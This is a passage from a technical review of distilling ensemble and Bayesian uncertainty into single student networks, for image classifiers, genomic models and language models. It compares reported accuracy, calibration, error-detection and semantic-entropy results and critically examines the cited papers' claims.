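The fit can still be poor. For the ensemble split between 99/1 and 1/99, the most likely Dirichlet distribution has both parameters at about 0.24. Its total uncertainty is correct, but its data uncertainty is 0.26 and its model uncertainty is 0.43, compared with 0.056 and 0.637 for the ensemble. A Dirichlet distribution can't place many draws near the two extremes without also placing a good number in between.

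The loss also takes some care to optimise, because trained networks are nearly certain about most of their training images, while a new student's distribution peaks near equal probabilities, so the two hardly overlap. Malinin and colleagues began with a temperature of 10 for both the ensemble's predictions and the student's parameters, and lowered it to 1 during training. The starting temperature had to be at least 5. Ensemble size mattered less, as 20 members worked about as well as 100.

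A more serious problem appeared in a test on artificial data, with three classes arranged as spiral arms. In some areas far from the training points, the student's estimate of model uncertainty was low even though the ensemble members disagreed. The student's training had not included the ensemble's predictions there. Ensemble members also agree more on their training data than on new data, so the stored predictions understate their usual disagreement. Malinin and colleagues fixed the student's estimates in the spiral test by adding a ring of distant points to its training data, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. Such extra inputs need no correct labels, but whoever chooses them has to guess which unfamiliar inputs the student will receive.

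### Errors and unfamiliar images

To test how well the student could flag its mistakes, Malinin and colleagues imagined a perfect reviewer who corrects its answers from least to most confident. The prediction rejection ratio measures how much this order improves on random checking, as a share of the largest possible improvement, taken over every possible number of checks. Random order scores 0, and an order that puts every mistake first scores 100. The tests used three sets of small photographs, with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

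| Test set | Measure | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary distillation | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Errors (%) | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| | Rejection ratio | 84.6 | 86.8 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Errors (%) | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| | Rejection ratio | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| TinyImageNet | Errors (%) | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| | Rejection ratio | 70.8 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 |

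The Dirichlet student ranked its errors better than the ordinary student on all three datasets, but by less than one point on each. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between training runs only on TinyImageNet. Calibration improved more, with ECE falling from 0.082 to 0.049 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.148 to 0.072 on TinyImageNet.

These rankings used the student's ordinary confidence, which was better at finding errors than its model uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, a precision-recall score for finding errors was 68.3 with confidence and 63.4 with model uncertainty. This fits the 50/50 example, since an ambiguous input can lead to an error even when all the members agree.

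The method had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar images. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. The table uses model uncertainty for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students, and total uncertainty for the others, which have no separate measure of model uncertainty. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Single network | Ensemble | Ordinary distillation | Dirichlet student | Dirichlet student, extra images |
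|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.913 | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.914 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| TinyImageNet / LSUN | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.753 |

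With CIFAR as the familiar set, the student trained by ordinary distillation was worse at recognising unfamiliar images than a single network trained on labels. The Dirichlet student recovered much of the ensemble's advantage. The best results were partly due to extra images, since these also raised the ordinary student's score from 0.738 to 0.806 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and LSUN the unfamiliar one.

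The Dirichlet students were more uncertain about unfamiliar images than the ensemble was. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's predictions not following a Dirichlet distribution, which forces the student to make its own distribution too wide in order to cover them. The extra uncertainty did little harm to the ranking of images by uncertainty, because it widened the gap between unfamiliar and familiar images.

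### Why training failed with many classes

The likelihood loss stopped working on larger problems. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get it to begin converging with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or with the 40,000 tokens of a translation model. They traced the failure to the gradient for each logit:

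∂L/∂z_c = α_c · [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln π_c⁽ᵐ⁾]

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The logarithm is the source of the trouble, because it becomes very large and negative for tiny probabilities. In one of their examples, an untrained student has every parameter equal to 1, and the target gives 99.99% to one class and divides the remaining 0.01% equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, the gradient has a size of about 7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the 999 unlikely ones. Together the unlikely classes pull more than 1,000 times as hard as the likely one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the two sides would balance. The student therefore spends its training on whether a hopeless class deserves one chance in ten million or one in a hundred million, and learns little about the classes that could be right.

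Ryabinin and colleagues repaired this in two steps. They first summarised each set of ensemble predictions as a single Dirichlet distribution, the proxy target, with parameters

β_c = π̄_c · β₀ + 1

β₀ = (K − 1) / (2 Σ_c π̄_c [ln π̄_c − (1/M) Σₘ ln π_c⁽ᵐ⁾])

The bracketed term is the gap between the logarithm of the average and the average of the logarithms. It shrinks to zero as the members approach agreement, which makes β₀ large and the target narrow. The researchers then trained the student to minimise KL(student ‖ proxy). With this loss, the likely class keeps its influence as the number of classes grows. The opposite direction, KL(proxy ‖ student), has the same trouble with unlikely classes as the original loss.

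The added 1 makes training more stable but limits the shapes the target distribution can take. A Dirichlet distribution peaks at the extremes only when its parameters are below 1. For the ensemble split between 99/1 and 1/99, the proxy's parameters are both about 1.15, which makes all possible class probabilities almost equally likely. Ryabinin and colleagues accept this because they want the student to rank inputs by disagreement, not to reproduce the distribution's exact shape.

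On ImageNet, the new student was as accurate as an ordinary one distilled from the same ten networks (77.1% against 77.0%) and equally well calibrated. It was better calibrated under distribution shift. On artistic renderings of the same objects, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.161 for the ordinary student and 0.098 for the ensemble. But the ordinary student was slightly better at detecting shifted images on three of the four test sets, and on those three the new student's total uncertainty detected them better than its model uncertainty did.

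Translation from English to German gave almost the opposite result. The table shows AUROC for telling ordinary English sentences from four kinds of unusual input:

| Unusual input | Ordinary student | New student, total uncertainty | New student, model uncertainty | Ensemble, model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English in scrambled order | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| Transcribed speech | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.737 |
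| German sentences | 0.354 | 0.383 | 0.709 | 0.824 |
| French sentences | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.601 | 0.736 |

An AUROC of 0.159 means that the student's total uncertainty was usually lower for French than for English, so a rule based on it would have flagged the wrong sentences. Model uncertainty was usually higher for French, as it should be, but it brought no clear benefit for finding bad translations of normal English text. On that task, the rejection ratio was 35.8 with model uncertainty and 35.9 with total uncertainty, compared with 35.6 for the ordinary student. Even the ensemble's best ratio was only 30.2.

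### The deep latent factor model

Researchers have since used Dirichlet students for language models too, while other work has looked for distributions that fit ensembles better. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat each teacher as a random variation on one underlying function. For a single numerical output, the student is

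f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀZ

where μ(x) is the average prediction, Φ(x) is a list of q numbers that the network computes from the input, and Z is a list of q random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each teacher corresponds to one value of Z. To imitate a new ensemble member, the developer draws Z once and keeps it for all inputs.

This way, the student learns how the teachers' deviations on different inputs are correlated, which a Dirichlet student cannot express. Suppose q is 1, and Φ is 0.5 for one house and 0.4 for another. A member with Z = 1 predicts a higher price than average for both houses, and one with Z = −1 predicts a lower price for both. In general, the variance of the prediction at x is Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x), and its covariance with the prediction at x′ is Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′).

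For classification, the model varies the logits in the same way before the softmax turns them into probabilities. For each input, this gives a logistic-normal distribution, which Malinin and colleagues suggested in 2019 as a possible replacement for the Dirichlet.

Training alternates between estimating which values of Z best explain each teacher and adjusting the network to fit the teachers' predictions. Park and colleagues recommend training on validation data, because the student should learn from inputs similar to those it will be used on. Since the teachers did not train on these inputs, this should also avoid the artificially strong agreement that occurred with the earlier method.

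They compared several kinds of student on CIFAR images. Negative log-likelihood is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct class.

| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher ensemble | 94.2 | 0.154 | 0.009 |
| | Separate small students | 92.9 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| | Proxy-target student | 90.9 | 0.286 | 0.021 |
| | Latent factor student | 93.4 | 0.225 | 0.028 |
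| CIFAR-100 | Teacher ensemble | 81.4 | 0.717 | 0.014 |
| | Separate small students | 79.3 | 1.041 | 0.129 |
| | Proxy-target student | 67.6 | 1.236 | 0.074 |
| | Latent factor student | 79.7 | 0.897 | 0.095 |

The proxy-target student had a lower ECE than Park and colleagues' latent factor student on both sets, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others and single out its ECE. The proxy-target student's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 12 percentage points worse, however, so the latent factor student offers the better combination of accuracy and calibration. It is still much less well calibrated than its teachers. None of the three measures isolates discrimination, so the comparison does not show which student would best flag its errors.

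The paper also reports good results under distribution shift, but in that experiment Park and colleagues changed the labels of CIFAR-10 images and retrained the last part of the model. This tests how quickly the model adapts to a new task, not whether it becomes less confident on unfamiliar images.

### Predicting a number and its spread

When the answer is a number, a student can learn the teachers' disagreement more directly. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues apply this approach in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* to networks that predict how strongly a DNA sequence regulates genes. They presented their method, DEGU, at a workshop in 2025 and published the full paper in 2026.

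DEGU starts with ten networks trained from different random starts. For each sequence it computes the average μ and the standard deviation σ of their ten predictions, and trains a student with two outputs to minimise

L = (μ̂ − μ)² + (σ̂ − σ)²

averaged over all sequences. If the teachers' predictions for a sequence average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the student learns to output 2.0 and 0.3. The student has the same design as each teacher, so it needs about a tenth of the ensemble's computation. It was also more accurate than a network trained directly on the measurements. With a quarter of the data on fruit-fly DNA, it did about as well as ordinary training on all of it.

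The predicted spread correlated strongly with the teachers' actual spread on test sequences. But when Zhou and colleagues used it to build 95% intervals, μ̂ ± 1.96σ̂, far fewer than 95% of the measurements fell inside. The spread of the teachers' predictions doesn't include the noise in the experiment. If the teachers' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5, an interval based on the teachers alone would contain only about 30% of the measurements.

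DEGU can therefore train a third output on the variation between repeated experiments, which is a form of data uncertainty. The total is

σ_total = √(σ_model² + σ_data²)

Predicting experimental noise from a DNA sequence was difficult, but intervals that accounted for it were much better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues then applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to correct the width of intervals. They divided each validation error by the predicted uncertainty, took the 95th percentile of these ratios, and multiplied all later uncertainties by that number. Coverage, the share of measurements that fell inside their intervals, was then close to 95% for every method they tried.

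That is little evidence about flagging, because the correction does not change how the uncertainties are ranked. The correction's guarantee also assumes that new sequences resemble the validation data, so it does not cover distribution shift.

Zhou and colleagues tested DEGU on mutated sequences, ranging from a few changed letters to a complete shuffle. They compared the student's average prediction with that of an ensemble, but did not examine the student's predicted spread. Distillation brought the student's average prediction closer to the ensemble's. Adding altered sequences to the training data, with the teachers' predictions as targets, brought it closer still, much as extra inputs had helped the Dirichlet student.

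One experiment did compare uncertainty with accuracy under a shift. The student predicted the effects of single-letter DNA changes, a task it had not trained on, at four sites in the human genome. Zhou and colleagues ranked the changes by total uncertainty and measured the correlation between predicted and actual effects among the most confident 25%, 50% and 75%. At one site, in the gene PKLR, correlation was higher for the most confident predictions, but the pattern varied across the four sites. Correlation is also hard to interpret here because it depends on the spread of the true effects. The student's data uncertainty was higher for effects near zero and its model uncertainty was higher for large ones, so selecting by uncertainty changes that spread. The result is encouraging for PKLR but does not show that DEGU's uncertainty tracks error under distribution shift in general.

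A student that perfectly reproduces the ensemble's disagreement will still miss mistakes that all the members share. *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models* (Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of Basenji2, another network that predicts gene activity from DNA. The copies agreed on sequences similar to their training data and often disagreed on genetic variants and personal genomes. But many of the predictions on which they agreed were wrong, both for familiar sequences and for variants. Networks with the same design and training data can learn the same mistake, and a student trained on their disagreement will then report low model uncertainty for a wrong answer.

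## A language-model classifier distilled from many prompts

A single language model can serve as an ensemble, because rewording the prompt or slightly changing the weights produces varied predictions. Each variation, however, requires another pass through the network. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained students to approximate the combined result in one pass. Their teachers and students all use Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, so distillation reduces the number of passes but not the size of the model.

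### Two ways to vary one model

The first teacher, Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (BayesPE), classifies each text under roughly 10 to 20 prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. It then takes a weighted average of the predictions. The prompts' weights wᵢ come from a small set of labelled texts and maximise

Σⱼ [Σᵢ wᵢ log p(yⱼ | θᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ]

where θᵢ is a prompt, xⱼ is a text and yⱼ is its correct class. The first term favours prompts under which the model gives the correct classes a high probability. The second stops one prompt from taking all the weight. At the optimum, each weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the correct classes receive under that prompt. If there were two prompts, with geometric means of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. Mistral's own parameters don't change.

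The second teacher fine-tunes Mistral with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices. The Laplace approximation then places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values, and each draw from it gives a slightly different model. Nemani and colleagues chose 10,000 draws to be cautious.

They fine-tuned two kinds of student with LoRA. The softmax student learns the teacher's average prediction. The Dirichlet student learns from all the separate predictions, using the likelihood loss of Malinin and colleagues, and computes its parameters as

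α_c = 1 + ln(1 + exp(z_c))

Neither loss uses the correct labels, but they are used to decide when to stop training. Training stops when the student's probabilities for the correct classes have not improved for five passes through the data, and the best version is kept.

The four tasks were labelling Amazon reviews and film-review sentences (SST2) as positive or negative, detecting spam among YouTube comments, and sorting Yahoo questions into ten topics. BayesPE took 4,336 seconds to classify the Amazon test set and the Dirichlet student took 252, a 17-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 14-fold on SST2, 11-fold on YouTube and 36-fold on Yahoo. The Yahoo speed-up is larger than the approximate number of prompts, so fewer passes can't explain all of it. The softmax student was about as fast as the Dirichlet student. Neither should be noticeably faster than Mistral answering a single prompt.

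### Accuracy and calibration

| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%), BayesPE teacher | ECE, BayesPE teacher | Accuracy (%), Laplace teacher | ECE, Laplace teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Teacher | 95.9 | 0.021 | 97.3 | 0.009 |
| | Dirichlet student | 95.8 | 0.011 | 96.6 | 0.010 |
| | Softmax student | 95.7 | 0.013 | 96.5 | 0.013 |
| SST2 | Teacher | 95.5 | 0.029 | 96.1 | 0.020 |
| | Dirichlet student | 95.4 | 0.017 | 96.1 | 0.019 |
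| | Softmax student | 95.2 | 0.025 | 96.4 | 0.010 |
| YouTube | Teacher | 87.5 | 0.031 | 93.2 | 0.015 |
| | Dirichlet student | 90.0 | 0.097 | 93.2 | 0.021 |
| | Softmax student | 89.2 | 0.015 | 92.9 | 0.019 |
| Yahoo | Teacher | 59.3 | 0.194 | 71.7 | 0.022 |
| | Dirichlet student | 61.0 | 0.042 | 73.2 | 0.012 |
| | Softmax student | 60.9 | 0.123 | 73.1 | 0.009 |

Both students roughly matched their teachers' accuracy. The Dirichlet student had the lower ECE on three of the four tasks when BayesPE was the teacher, and the softmax student had the lower ECE on three of the four when Laplace was. Most of these differences are small. The large one on Yahoo is unreliable because the softmax student's ECE there had a standard deviation of 0.071 over three training runs.

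The clearest failure is on YouTube, where the BayesPE-taught Dirichlet student had an ECE of 0.097, about three times its teacher's and six times the softmax student's. This may be because its output layer keeps every parameter above 1, so its confidence with two classes can't exceed (α₀ − 1)/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. On the YouTube test comments α₀ ranged from 2 to 12, so the student was never more than 92% confident, although 90% of its answers were right. It was probably underconfident on many easy comments.

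Short training may have contributed. YouTube has only 1,100 training comments, so the student made only about 300 updates in roughly four passes, compared with about 2,300 on Amazon. With the Laplace teacher, the student trained on YouTube for about 15 passes, and the ECE was 0.021.

The choice of prompt also affected accuracy. A student classifies each text using one prompt, normally the one with the highest BayesPE weight. On YouTube, the softmax student was 89.2% accurate with that prompt and 93.3% accurate with the lowest-weighted one.

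Nemani and colleagues report accuracy, ECE, likelihood and Brier scores, but they omit a measurement that is important for flagging, the AUROC for separating a student's right answers from its wrong ones. The published results therefore don't show how well the underconfident YouTube student ranked its answers.

### Did the students learn their teacher's uncertainty?

On Yahoo, the Dirichlet student had an ECE of 0.042, much better than the 0.194 of its teacher, BayesPE, so it did not simply reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A test with unfamiliar texts shows a larger difference from the teacher. Nemani and colleagues trained the students only on Amazon reviews and measured how well uncertainty separated those reviews from the other texts. The table gives AUROC for total uncertainty and for model uncertainty, with BayesPE as the teacher.

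| Unfamiliar texts | BayesPE, total | BayesPE, model | Softmax student, total | Dirichlet student, total | Dirichlet student, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Yahoo | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On SST2, the teacher's AUROC of 0.40 means that it was usually less uncertain about film reviews than about Amazon reviews. The softmax student behaved similarly. The Dirichlet student, with an AUROC of 0.82, was usually more uncertain about the film reviews, which imitating the teacher can't explain. Nemani and colleagues attribute the change to early stopping or to the regularising effect of the Dirichlet output, but they didn't test which one is responsible.

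The formula for the Dirichlet parameters suggests a possible mechanism. Suppose a familiar review gives logits of 40 and −2, and an unfamiliar one gives 4 and −2. Softmax confidence falls only from almost 1 to 0.998. The Dirichlet student's confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.82, because it depends on the size of the larger logit as well as the gap between the two. If unfamiliar texts tend to produce smaller logits, this student will be less confident about them even if its teacher is not.

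This may not help on SST2's film reviews. Classifying them takes the same judgment as classifying Amazon reviews, and BayesPE got about 95% of both right when its prompt weights came from the matching task. If the Amazon-trained student was also right about most film reviews, its extra uncertainty would cause needless flags, but the paper doesn't report the student's accuracy on film reviews.

The AUROC of 1.00 on Yahoo reflects the number of classes at least as much as any recognition of unfamiliar text. Entropy can reach ln 10, or 2.30 nats, with ten classes, but only ln 2, or 0.69, with two. The student's average on Yahoo was 2.16, so its predictions were close to even over the ten topics, as one would expect from a model trained only to separate positive from negative reviews. Almost any such prediction has a higher entropy than the least certain prediction on an Amazon review. This advantage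 disappears in ordinary use, where the classes stay the same.

The split between data and model uncertainty did not transfer well either. On YouTube comments, the teacher's total uncertainty averaged 0.25, of which 0.08 was model uncertainty. The Dirichlet student's total averaged 0.60, of which only 0.03 was model uncertainty, so nearly all of its uncertainty counted as ambiguity in the text.

Part of the problem is built into the design. With two classes, model uncertainty is highest when both parameters are as small as possible, and here they can't fall below 1. With parameters of 1 and 1, total uncertainty is ln 2 and data uncertainty is 0.5, so the student's model uncertainty can't exceed

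ln 2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19

An ensemble split evenly between 99/1 and 1/99 has a model uncertainty of 0.637. This student can reach only 0.19, with a data uncertainty of 0.50, so disagreement between prompts is represented mainly as ambiguity in the text. Malinin and colleagues' student could get closer because it allowed parameters below 1. However, the averages on YouTube are well below the 0.19 limit, so the limit can't be the only reason the student's model uncertainty was so low.

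If α₀ is fixed at one value for every text, the student cannot vary its level of evidence between texts. With the Laplace teacher, however, fixing α₀ at five times the number of classes gave better accuracy and ECE on SST2 and YouTube than learning it did, in a comparison based on a single run. So α₀, which distinguishes a Dirichlet student from a softmax student, was of little use for calibration on those two tasks.

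### Objections to evidential learning

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities. Most versions learn from labelled examples alone, without a teacher. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that labels can't teach a network to report its model uncertainty faithfully. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the usual statistical way would require examples of probabilities drawn from it, but a label is only a single outcome.

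To illustrate their argument, suppose one learner has seen 6 heads in 10 tosses of a coin and another has seen 60,000 in 100,000. The second has much stronger evidence that the chance of heads is about 60%. A common type of loss averages the penalty over all the chances that the learner considers possible. For the usual penalties, such as log loss, spreading belief over several chances gives a higher loss than putting all of it on their average. Both learners therefore minimise the loss by putting all their belief on exactly 60%, which no longer reflects how much evidence each has.

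Many methods prevent this by adding a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a uniform distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a wide class of these losses aims for. In the usual case, the best parameters are

α_c(x) = 1 + p(c | x) / λ

where p(c | x) is the true probability of class c. For a fair coin, λ = 0.1 gives parameters of 6 and 6 and a model uncertainty of 0.04. With λ = 0.01 the parameters are 51 and 51, and model uncertainty is 0.005. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so the developer's choice of λ sets the model uncertainty for familiar inputs. Experiments agreed with this: accuracy rose as the researchers added training data, but reported model uncertainty hardly changed.

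Shen and colleagues also found that two of the earlier paper's three proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0, when it is −∞, and that one of the theorems fails once this is corrected. Their own result still supports the general criticism. They conclude that these networks can be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but do not measure uncertainty faithfully.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty* largely avoids this objection, because its teachers supply several sets of probabilities for each text, which labels can't provide. Shen and colleagues recommend distillation as the remedy. They trained several teachers on different random subsets of the data and distilled them into a Dirichlet student. On CIFAR images, this student and the one from Malinin and colleagues detected both unfamiliar images and their own errors better than label-trained evidential networks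 did, especially with 100 classes.

The student learns to reproduce the teacher's spread, so that spread needs to be a good measure of model uncertainty, which should shrink as training data accumulate. The Laplace distribution generally narrows with more data. With BayesPE, more labelled texts can change the prompts' weights but not the model's prediction under any prompt. BayesPE's spread measures how sensitive Mistral is to wording, and it can remain wide even with many labelled texts.

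*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to users' clicks, accepts the criticism that in theory its training does not converge on the right distribution. It cites the view that evidential learning is a useful heuristic, not an exact measurement. Such a heuristic is reasonable for flagging if it ranks errors well, but the Mistral experiments did not test whether it does.

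### Softmax students of Bayesian language models

A separate line of work keeps the ordinary softmax output. *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) distils a Bayesian version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher, BLoB, learns a distribution over the LoRA weights during fine-tuning and averages the predictions from ten draws. The student learns that average. To keep training stable, the loss starts with the teacher's most likely answer and gradually shifts to its full probabilities.

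The student had a lower ECE than its teacher on five of six sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions, with similar accuracy. The results show it with the best ECE of all the methods on only three sets, although Zhao and colleagues write that it was best on all six. They also took students trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested them on school science questions from ARC and on college-level chemistry and physics questions.

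| Test set | Accuracy (%), ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy (%), teacher | Accuracy (%), student | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, teacher | ECE, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 0.098 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| ARC, easy | 86.8 | 87.1 | 84.8 | 0.108 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| ARC, challenge | 81.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 0.145 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Chemistry | 45.8 | 42.7 | 39.6 | 0.325 | 0.167 | 0.137 |
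| Physics | 42.4 | 44.8 | 39.6 | 0.384 | 0.128 | 0.157 |

The student kept most of the teacher's calibration advantage under distribution shift without a Dirichlet output, but it was less accurate than both the teacher and the ordinary model on all four unfamiliar sets. Like the Mistral study, the comparison does not report AUROC for detecting errors. The student also has no separate measure of model uncertainty, but this may matter little for finding errors, since ordinary confidence detected them better than such measures in Malinin and colleagues' image experiments.

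Both kinds of student choose from a fixed list of classes, but Zhao and colleagues also extend their method to written answers. They sample a model's solutions to mathematics problems and count how often each final answer occurs. They then train the same model to write several candidate answers in one reply, and a small added network assigns each a probability. On 500 competition problems, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had an ECE of 0.090 after this training. Three separate attempts by the untrained model gave an ECE of 0.096 and used about twice as many tokens, but they included a correct answer on 84.4% of problems, compared with 79.8% for the trained model. On harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the trained model's ECE was still 0.40.

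## A small model that predicts when answers will vary

Asking a language model the same question many times shows how much its answers vary in meaning, but doing this for every user's question would take a lot of computation. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small student networks to predict the spread of the answers before the language model writes any of them. The students only predict this spread, and the language model, which is their teacher, still answers the questions.

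### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word does not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning instead. They sample ten answers to a question and use another language model to check which of them imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions form a cluster. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the clusters:

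SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. The simplest estimate is the share of sampled answers in that cluster. If six answers out of ten mean 1912, three mean 1913 and one means 1915, semantic entropy is 0.90. It is 0 if all ten have the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

High semantic entropy indicates that the answer depends on chance. A language model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and then answer KRAS G12D on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. The clustering of answers by meaning sometimes fails. For example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters, although either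 would have answered the question.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts at five to ten times that of a single answer. Comparing the answers adds to this, since 32 answers form 496 pairs. A deployed system would have to do this work for every question, including the many it would never flag.

### From hidden states to a distribution of meanings

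While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small model that predicts something from a hidden state. Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question, labelled the question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. Once trained, the probe can predict the label without extra answers. It worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the language model had begun to answer, as at the end of the answer.

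To check that the probe responded to uncertainty and not just to the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's prediction fell too.

Phillips and colleagues replace the probe's single number with a whole distribution. For each of 4,000 training questions, they sample 32 answers at a temperature of 1 and convert each answer into an embedding, which they compress to 16 numbers. The student, a network of about 0.6 to 10 million parameters, reads the language model's hidden state at the last token of the question. From this it computes a mixture of up to ten Gaussians over the embeddings:

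q(z | h) = Σₖ πₖ(h) · N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h))

Here h is the hidden state and z is an answer's embedding. Each Gaussian has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ and a width σₖ in every dimension. Training raises the mixture's average log-density at the 32 sampled answers. If half of them mean 1912 and half mean 1913, the best mixture has a narrow peak at each meaning.

The risk score is a form of entropy known as order-2 Rényi entropy:

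H₂ = −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz

The integral is large when two random draws from the mixture are likely to land close together. In one dimension, a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an H₂ of −1.04, while two equally weighted, well-separated Gaussians of the same width have an H₂ of −0.34. Phillips and colleagues chose this entropy because it has an exact formula for Gaussian mixtures, so computing it requires no sampling.

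### How well the student finds errors

The tests used seven language models with three to eight billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from the MMLU questions that make sense without the multiple-choice options. Phillips and colleagues compared their student with the standard deviation of the 32 sampled embeddings, which they call teacher dispersion. They also tested semantic entropy, a semantic entropy probe, and a probe trained on whether the language model's answers were correct.

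| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU | Extra answers per question in use | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 | None |
| Correctness probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | None | Correctness labels |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | None | Sampled answers, clustered |
| Student | 0.708 | 0.623 | None | Sampled answers, embedded |
| Teacher dispersion | 0.699 | 0.647 | 32 | None |

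The language models got about 40% of the TriviaQA questions wrong. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions of equal width, flagging the riskiest 200 of 1,000 questions would catch about 132 errors with the student, 149 with the correctness probe and 158 with semantic entropy. Picking 200 at random would catch 80, so the student is useful, but the correctness probe is simpler, just as fast in use, and would catch more errors. Like the student, the semantic entropy probe needs no correctness labels, and it beat the student for all seven language models on TriviaQA.

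The student's narrow lead over its teacher on TriviaQA is also less impressive than it looks. Compressing the embeddings to 16 numbers makes the student's task easier but discards information about the answers. With 128 numbers, the AUROC of teacher dispersion rises to 0.757, while the student's stays near 0.70. For each language model, Phillips and colleagues tested 64 student designs with different combinations of width, depth and number of Gaussians. The student's 0.708 is the average for the best design for each model, while the average over all designs was about 0.66. They appear to have chosen the best designs using the same test scores they report, which would make 0.708 a somewhat optimistic estimate.

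The student often fails to reproduce its teacher's ranking of questions. The rank correlation between the student's entropy and teacher dispersion averaged 0.60 for Ministral 8B, 0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Qwen3 4B. Students that tracked their teacher more closely generally found errors better, so Phillips and colleagues recommend measuring this correlation before deployment. But Llama 3.2 3B's student had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.666 for teacher dispersion, and imitation alone can't explain that gain. It may arise because the two scores measure different things. Moving two clusters of answers further apart raises the answers' standard deviation but hardly changes the entropy.

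Students trained on one question set and tested on the other lost 0.04 to 0.05 in AUROC. The test did not include the correctness probe, which might have lost more. In experiments by Kossen and colleagues, correctness probes and semantic entropy probes did about equally well on familiar tasks, but the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher on new ones.

### Checking a finished answer

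A probe gives one number for the whole question. The student's distribution can also score a particular answer by the density at that answer's embedding. Phillips and colleagues tried this in three ways.

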